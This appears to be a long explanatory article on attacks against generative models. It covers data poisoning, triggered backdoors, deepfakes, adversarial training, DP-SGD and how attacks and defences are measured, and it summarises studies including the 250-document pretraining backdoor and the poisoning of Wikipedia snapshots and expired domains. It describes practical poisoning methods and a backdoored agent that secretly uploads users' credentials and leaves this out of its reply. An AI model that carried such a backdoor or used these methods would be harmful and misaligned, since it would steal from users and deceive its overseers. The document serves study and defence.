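# Data poisoning and deepfakes as threats to generative models, and what adversarial training and differential privacy do about them

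## The threats, the defences and the measures

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, audio or video resembling their training data. This dependence on data leaves them open to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training material to make the finished model behave as they want. Deepfakes are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people, made with generative models. They mostly harm people rather than models, although fakes posted online can also end up in the training data for later models. Two training methods are prominent among the proposed defences. Adversarial training shows a model inputs built to fool it during training. Differentially private training limits how much any single training record can influence the resulting model.

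Data poisoning predates today's generative models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The early targets were small classifiers with modest training sets. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than its developers could read, and most of this text comes from people they don't know.

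### Where outsiders can put data into a model

Web-scale datasets rarely come as one finished file. Some are lists of web addresses with captions or labels, from which each user downloads the images afresh; others are periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers could poison both kinds. With the lists, an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve new images from the old addresses. The dataset's curator saw a harmless image, but anyone who downloads it later gets the attacker's. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Buying a domain doesn't let an attacker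 change the captions, though, because those are stored in the published list.

Poisoning a snapshot takes good timing rather than money. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshot procedure visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before its turn. The editors then repair the live page, but the snapshot keeps the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy for each weakness. Curators can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file that changes if the file does, and snapshot-takers can randomise the order of their visits or hold back recent edits until moderators have seen them. Hash checks also reject images that their owners have merely resized. Curators of six of the ten datasets adopted the checks. The study showed that an outsider could get material into a dataset, but not what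 that material would do to a model trained on it. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

Developers then filter the data. They discard duplicates, junk and material they consider harmful, and may look for signs of tampering. An outside attacker adds no data at this stage, but their poisoned items must get through the filter. Data-cleaning tools mostly rely on poisoned items looking different from their neighbours. Vassilev and colleagues report that such tools work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data than when the poisoned items are few and inconspicuous.

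In pretraining, the first and longest phase, a language model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus, while an image generator learns to reproduce the pictures in its collection. This phase gives attackers no new opportunity, because the model only learns from the data that passed the filter.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward for further training. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, but people write much of them by hand, often with many contributors, which gives a dishonest one an opening. One attack in the taxonomy poisons the preference data so that including a particular word in any request later makes the model give forbidden answers.

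Customers often fine-tune the model on their own data. A customer may unknowingly download a poisoned public dataset, or may be the attacker, using a developer's fine-tuning service to strip out safety training. The base model may also come from a hostile supplier, with a backdoor that can persist through the customer's fine-tuning. In a small dataset, a few poisoned samples make up a large share. One of the attacks re-run in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) used 20 poisoned samples out of 440, or about 4.5%. Nobody could hope to poison that share of a pretraining corpus, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the dataset can give very different impressions of the same attack.

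### Kinds of poisoning, and how prompt injection differs

Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. In the classic case, an attacker targets a spam filter by sending messages that users will mark as spam but that contain words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail until its owner turns it off. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal damage on this scale.

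Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to one input, or a handful, and leaves the rest alone. The attacker needs no access after training: the victim asks the ordinary question and gets the planted answer. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe the task as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Write X_c for the clean training data, X_p for the poison, x_t for the input the attacker cares about and y_adv for the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

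the X_p that minimises L(F(x_t, θ′), y_adv), where θ′ minimises the training loss on X_p and X_c together.

Here F is the model, θ′ its parameters after training, and L the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the output and the stated answer. Every candidate poison changes θ′, so an exact solution would require retraining the victim's model for each candidate. Practical attacks use shortcuts such as the feature collision, in which the attacker adjusts a picture of, say, a dog until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target picture, while a person still sees a dog. The label "dog" therefore looks correct to a human checker, and the network learns to label the target a dog as well.

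A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In the 2017 BadNets attack, which Vassilev and colleagues name as the first backdoor attack, researchers stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the researchers chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first altering the training data and later presenting the trigger when the model is in use, but one backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a backdoored language model usually behaves normally on clean text and as the attacker intends on text with the trigger, which is why an ordinary test suite will miss the backdoor. In a generative model, the planted behaviour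 can be a false summary or insecure program code instead of a wrong label.

Prompt injection is often called poisoning too, but it happens after training. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that the model will later read, and the model follows it because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. The model's parameters don't change, so deleting the page ends the attack, whereas a backdoor is present in every copy of the model. Researchers use the term "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker plants a document in the library that a system searches before it answers, but this is also prompt injection because it leaves the parameters unchanged. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts together because in all of them data damages a model. Timing matters more for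 choosing a defence, since a change to the training procedure can help against poisoned records but not against a web page the model reads after training.

### Deepfakes and whom they harm

A deepfake is a generated or altered image, video or audio recording that falsely depicts a real person. Examples include a cloned voice on a phone call and a face swapped into a film. A generated portrait of a person who does not exist is not a deepfake.

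A deepfake can harm the person it shows even when nobody believes it. A fabricated sexual image humiliates its subject even when it is labelled as artificial. Protecting that person requires stopping people from making or spreading the image.

Deepfakes harm the viewers they deceive, and those viewers can be machines. ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, most of them part of a wave of fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit. Vassilev and colleagues, who describe the episode, list deepfakes among the methods used, along with masks and pictures of other people, but they do not count each method separately, so the total does not show how common deepfakes were. A detector is the obvious tool against this sort of deception.

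Deepfakes can also affect models trained later. If a crawler collects a fake portrait with a caption naming its subject, the training data for the next model will include a false example of what that person looks like. This can happen by accident, but if someone posted the picture so that a crawler would collect it, the deepfake is also data poisoning. A good detector might help by filtering such images out of the training data, but it does little for the person pictured, who needed help before the image spread.

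### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have used printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition systems, and black and white stickers to mislead road-sign classifiers. The changes can also be too faint for a person to notice.

Many faint changes to an image can add up to a large change in a detector's output. A crude deepfake detector might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the products, with a total above zero meaning "fake". An attacker could lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raise every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, so a fake that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5 and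 passes as real. The same idea works on deep networks, although they are not simple sums. An attacker who can see inside the network calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss most.

Adversarial training builds this attack into the learning process. It looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ].

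In this expression, f_θ is the model, x an input, y its correct label and d the change an attacker makes to the input. The size of that change by some agreed measure, such as the largest alteration to any one pixel, is ‖d‖, and the perturbation budget ρ is its upper limit. E denotes the average over the training data.

The inner step, the maximum, simulates an attack by holding the model fixed and searching for the d within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the budget if it has gone outside. The outer step, the minimum, is the defence. It holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts θ so that the model gives the correct label y despite the changes. The search starts again after each adjustment because the previous attacks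 were computed for the old θ.

With ten search steps, each update in adversarial training takes about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. Vassilev and colleagues add that the method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that the computation it needs may become prohibitive for models that combine several kinds of data, because the possible combinations multiply. For text, "small change" needs a new definition before the formula applies, because a word can't change by 0.02 as a pixel can, and a substitute word has to preserve the meaning of the sentence.

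The formula has two limits. The search finds a bad d that is not guaranteed to be the worst one, so the model learns to resist the attacks its trainers could find, and a stronger search in training generally yields a more resistant model. More importantly for poisoning, the formula lets the attacker alter x but not the label y or the collection of training pairs. Poisoning changes that collection, which the formula does not account for, so experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training helps against it.

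### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy concerns the training records. Researchers devised it to protect the people behind the data, and it rests on a comparison between two possible training runs. Let D₀ and D₁ be datasets that differ in at most one record. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

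Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ.

The result here is the trained model. The inequality caps how much more likely any kind of model can become because one record was different. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases when this bound fails. With δ at zero, an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 0 allows no difference, which would also mean that the model had learned nothing from its data. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses this definition, with "differ" meaning that one record replaces another. Other authors add or remove a record instead, so two published values of ε are not always comparable.

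ε limits how accurately an attacker who sees the finished model can guess which of the two datasets produced it. If the datasets are equally likely beforehand and δ is zero, the attacker's accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for an ε of 1, 88% for 2 and 99.97% for 8. Organisations still use large values because smaller ones make results less accurate. The 2020 US Census release had an ε of 19.61, and at that level the formal bound rules out almost nothing. Actual leakage may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst conceivable dataset and attacker, but testing has to show this because the theorem doesn't.

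The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record, matters as much as ε. It may be an image, a stretch of text or everything from one user. If the unit is an image and a person appears in fifty of them, the stated ε does not describe that person's protection. The bound also loosens as more records are changed, which matters for poisoning because attackers seldom change only one.

The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. The ordinary version takes a small random batch of examples, works out which change to the parameters would reduce the average error on the batch, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. DP-SGD works as follows.

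1. Draw a random batch of b examples and compute a separate gradient for each. Ordinary training needs only the average.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C: if the gradient g is longer than C, multiply it by C/‖g‖, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is a noise level chosen in advance.
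5. Divide by b, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

For example, a model might have two parameters, with a batch of two examples and C = 1. The first example's gradient is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping multiplies it by 1/5, giving (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. The second gradient, (0.3, 0.4), has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.9), and dividing by the batch size of 2 gives (0.2, 0.95). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.02, −0.095).

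Clipping ensures that no example, however strange, can contribute a vector longer than C, and the noise is there to drown out a contribution of that size. One without the other is not enough. A clipped gradient with no noise still leaves an exact trace, and noise without clipping could never be large enough to hide an example whose gradient had no upper limit. The noise in the worked example is more than half as long as the sum it is added to, but in practice batches are far bigger, and the sum grows with the batch while the noise does not. Each step gives away a little more information, and the final ε depends on the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps. (Jagielski and colleagues average the clipped gradients before they add noise, so their σ is on a different scale from the one above.)

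Differential privacy caps the influence of each training record. This ought to limit a poisoner as well as protect a patient or a customer, which is why a privacy method is included among the defences against poisoning. The cap does not stop an attacker from copying the model through repeated queries. It also does not protect a person whose photograph a user uploads to a finished generator, because that photograph was never a training record.

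### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. It needs a baseline. If a model writes insecure code in 20% of cases without the trigger and 25% with it, the trigger has a small effect.

Clean accuracy, the model's performance on ordinary inputs with no attack present, should be reported alongside the attack success rate. High clean accuracy helps poisoning go unnoticed, and after a defence is applied it shows that the model still works well. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a small language model on poisoned worked reasoning, then trained it further on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks fell too. Some of the apparent protection may therefore have come from the model becoming worse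 at reasoning of every kind, including the planted kind.

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of correct responses to inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, such as a three-word trigger phrase with one word missing. The higher the figure, the more precise the backdoor and the less likely ordinary users are to set it off by accident.

The usual measure of robustness to adversarial examples is accuracy within a budget ρ. Testers attack each input with changes no larger than ρ and count how often the model is still right. The result is meaningless without ρ and the way of measuring the size of a change. It may also overstate the true worst-case accuracy, because testers can miss damaging changes. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction, removes that doubt.

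Detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold that the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two genuine items score 0.5 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

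A detector with a good AUC can still be useless as an alarm when fakes are rare. In a million clips of which 1,000 are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips will flag 900 fakes and 49,950 genuine clips. Fewer than one in fifty of its alarms will be correct.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All of these figures depend on which attack the testers ran. A new defence may stop every published attack only because their designers didn't know about it. An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and plans around it.

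Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning to audit the privacy of training methods. They trained models many times with and without poisoned records, measured how reliably they could tell the two groups apart, and calculated from that the smallest ε the training method could have. They first tried a standard backdoor attack against training with gradient clipping but no noise, on a dataset of small clothing photographs. Clipping alone has no formal privacy guarantee, but the audit showed only that ε was at least 0.11, which would mean very strong privacy if it were the true ε. The attack was weak because it relied on poison with very large gradients, which clipping had reduced. The researchers then designed poison that pushes the model in the direction where it normally varies least, so that a small push is easier to detect. Against full DP-SGD, which both clips gradients and adds noise, the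 redesigned attack gave lower bounds on ε about ten times higher than earlier methods had.

Researchers have also repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten proposed detectors, Anish Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on obscured gradients, and a later group broke thirteen more. Obscured gradients stall the attacker's usual search but leave the model's weak spots in place, so an attacker who estimates the gradient another way can still find them.

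*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how much attackers can gain by adapting to a defence. It studies attackers who try to infer from a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, whether particular data went into training. Removing the most revealing tokens cut the original attacker's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but two attackers who knew of the removal and measured something else reached 0.653 and 0.694.

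Testers have to decide what an adaptive attacker may know. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its internal parameters, and gets up to ten rounds of trial and error. This follows an old rule of security engineering, that a protection should still work when the enemy knows how it is built. Surviving such a test is better evidence that a defence works than surviving a fixed list of attacks, but it is not proof. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against printed patches that hide objects from a camera system, and found one that adaptive attacks easily bypassed and another that held up. The paper attributes the second defence's success partly to a complicated component that made gradients hard to optimise. That explanation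 is a reason for caution, given what happened to the seven conference defences.

Real attackers may not go to so much trouble. Vassilev and colleagues cite an investigation of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. Failure under adaptive attack still matters, because anyone who crops a picture until it gets past the detector is adapting too. But a test made up only of gradient searches can miss the attacks that a deployed system will face.

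## Poisoning language models with 250 documents

Until recently, researchers usually described the poison in a pretraining corpus as a percentage. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they need more training text. A widely used rule puts the best amount at about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that corpus, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

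Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters very little. With 250 documents, they planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

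### Gibberish after a trigger

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack is crude, but testers can check whether it has worked during pretraining. They couldn't do that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the model hasn't yet been trained to refuse and will complete a harmful prompt with or without a trigger.

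Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus size, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

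To tell gibberish from normal writing they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i ).

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, the same as if each token were picked at random from 50 equally likely options. Fluent prose has low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from their context, while random tokens have very high perplexity.

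The researchers gave each model 300 prompts from text outside the training data, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. The threshold is a judgement about quality, but its exact value matters little because the successful attacks ended with increases of more than 200.

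The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no more resistant. The backdoor became effective at a similar stage of training in all of them.

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the rule prescribes for the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may compensate for the smaller share by learning more from each example.

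### A fluent backdoor, and how it fades

A subtler behaviour than writing gibberish might have needed more poisoned samples as the corpus grew. To check, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point. The new poisoned texts switched from English to German for the 300 tokens after the trigger. At poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples again had similar attack success rates.

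When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into each training batch, the model had to see more of them in total before it learned the behaviour. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned samples it contains. In one test, they trained the model on entirely poisoned batches, starting from snapshots taken about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. Each time, the attack success rate was high after four batches, but with 1,024 sequences per batch, that meant about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The number needed therefore varies with the behaviour and with how the poison is spread across batches, even though it hardly varies with the amount of clean data.

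The language-switching backdoor was also hard to notice, because a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. Near-trigger accuracy fell at first but soon recovered when training continued on clean data. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore produce a more precise backdoor than poison that arrives late.

Further clean training also weakened the backdoor. After at least 1,700 more steps without poison, attack success had dropped from nearly 100%, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the decline was roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the clean training weakened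 the backdoor about as much as the previous doubling, so such a backdoor could take a very long time to disappear.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for experimenters to vary the clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Every dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples, so the model could learn to comply only when the trigger was present. The rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

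They saw the same in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. To make it answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The formula that best fitted these runs was

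attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. On the rounded figures in the formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the β needed for a given success rate by only about five. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same runs, so this one is a summary of their data and not a law.

The training settings mattered much more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a sixteenth of its earlier value. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

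*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of poisoned examples also determines the outcome for a more dangerous behaviour. The poisoned model was an agent, a language model that acts by running commands on a computer. It did what the user asked, but when the system date fell in 2026, it also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address and didn't mention this in its reply. The researchers ran 161 fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests that contained the trigger.

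The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when clean data was so scarce that 750 would have made up 49% of the total. With about 1,000 or more, it often did, but the result still depended partly on chance. Four runs on identical data with different random seeds ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, and their training losses were too similar for a developer to tell the runs apart by loss alone.

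This is weaker evidence that the poisoned share is unimportant than the earlier fine-tuning runs provided, because the clean data varied only fourfold instead of a hundredfold. Installation became more common as the poisoned share rose, from none of 18 runs in the lowest group to all four in the highest, with a dip in the middle. The floor of 750 is more persuasive evidence. It is also far higher than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a universal figure.

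The share of poisoned data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and with the smallest clean set the typical model leaked credentials on 94% of ordinary requests. The model learns from clean examples when not to misbehave, so an attacker who poisons too much of the data makes the backdoor easier to notice. The attacker in this study is the model's publisher, who can choose the whole training set. An outsider slipping documents into a web crawl would never reach such a share.

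### How far the pretraining result extends

The pretraining experiments cover two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents. They trained nothing above 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens, while the largest language models learn from trillions of tokens. The number of documents needed stayed constant across the range they tested, and nothing in the results suggests a sudden change just beyond it, but it is an extrapolation to say that 250 would be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens. They also did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. In a small test with examples designed to undo the language switch, Pythia's backdoor almost disappeared.

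The researchers also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, so the 250 counts only documents the model trained on. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. If a filter caught 99% of the planted documents, the attacker would need to publish 25,000 for 250 to survive. Such a filter would do more to prevent the attack than any amount of extra clean text, and long runs of random tokens are probably among the easier things to catch.

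### Getting documents into the corpus

How easily an outsider could place 250 documents in the training data depends on where developers get their text. The best study of this is still Carlini and colleagues' 2023 paper, which described buying expired domains and timing edits to Wikipedia.

The timing attack is more relevant to language models, since developers routinely train them on Wikipedia. At the time of the study, Wikipedia's official snapshots of its English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs copied the articles in order of ID number, at almost the same pace each time, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind the site, announced when each snapshot had begun. An attacker could predict when an article would be copied by checking how long after the start of the previous snapshot it had been copied, then adding that delay to the new start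 time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an edit timed this way would land within an hour of the right moment on average. In 18 months of records, about 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour.

An attacker has to edit an article late enough that the change is unlikely to be corrected before the snapshot, but early enough for the snapshot to include it. The researchers calculated that, with the best timing, malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could have reached a snapshot. Among 35 other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, largely because smaller editions are quicker to copy and their timing is easier to predict. The researchers worked from past records and edited nothing themselves, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing to stop an attacker well short of these totals. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds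 of thousands of articles, far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed.

Anyone who bought an expired domain could replace the images that a dataset listed there. To find out whether people still downloaded images from the original addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. New datasets were vulnerable too. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million images, for $1,000 on the day it was released, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

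In the revised version of the study, the researchers tested what such images do to a model. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, left the captions alone and trained a model that matches images with text. They succeeded 60% of the time in making it misclassify a chosen image, and more than 90% of the time in making a safety filter treat a chosen image as obscene. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried the attack. The only match was a domain whose new owner was serving advertisements.

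Hashes, one of the two proposed fixes, now come with six datasets, four of them from the LAION family. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the downloading tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes.

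Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a mistimed edit, given that editors took about two and a half hours on average to catch vandalism. Holding edits back for a day would cut the surviving vandalism by four-fifths. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

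Neither fix helps against an attacker who publishes their own pages and waits for a crawler to collect them. A general web archive such as Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare a page with, and no editors to undo a change. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them.

### Falsehoods without a trigger

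An attacker can also use such pages to spread a false belief without a trigger. AIhub, a website that explains AI research, gives the example of someone who fills free web pages with the claim that eating lettuce cures cancer, hoping a model will repeat it to anyone who asks about treatment.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack by replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A backdoor that fires almost every time is a much larger effect, even though 250 documents make up only about a sixth as large a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus. A small increase in wrong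 medical answers could still hurt many patients if enough of them used the model.

Souly and colleagues found that planting a triggered behaviour takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but they did not test misinformation, and the finding may not hold there. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so it does not contradict the planted behaviour. But every accurate page about a common treatment contradicts a false claim about it, and a larger corpus contains more of those pages. For misinformation, the number of poisoned documents may therefore matter less, and their share of the corpus more.

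The lack of a trigger also helps defenders, because a tester can provoke the bad behaviour with an ordinary medical question. The test has to cover the right subject, though, which general benchmarks evidently didn't. Alber and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The filter reached an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were harmful with the share of harmful answers that were flagged, and a perfect score is 100%. The filter checks the model's output, so it can work without anyone finding the poison in the training data, but it can only judge claims that the database covers.

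### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of AI industry insiders began asking the public to poison models. Their campaign, Poison Fountain, urges website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information prepared for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The campaign aims to weaken the models and draw attention to their vulnerability, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). The approach resembles that of Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures to disrupt image generators. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that the person who revealed the project works for a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous.

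The Register also reports that the October 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign, and says the paper showed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. The experiments don't support such a broad claim. The 250 documents ruined a model's writing only after the trigger, and the attack was designed to require normal behaviour everywhere else. Poison Fountain seems to aim at general damage, which is called availability poisoning, and the 72 pretraining runs give no evidence that 250 documents, or any similar number, would achieve it.

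Neither account of the campaign includes measurements from a trained model, so the campaign's effect, if any, is unknown. The project's openness may make it less effective, because developers can visit the same links, examine the pages and write a filter to exclude them.

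## A pretraining backdoor that survives into a deployed agent

Souly and colleagues tested their pretraining backdoors before post-training, but hardly anyone uses a model in that state, and post-training might erase the effects of the poisoning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether those effects persist, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

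The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or repeat a false fact. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, producing gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. It survived when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens.

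Safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor. Earlier in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors survived safety training, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning, after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the full corpus, may have been too weak to give coherent harmful answers.

### An agent that runs an attacker's script

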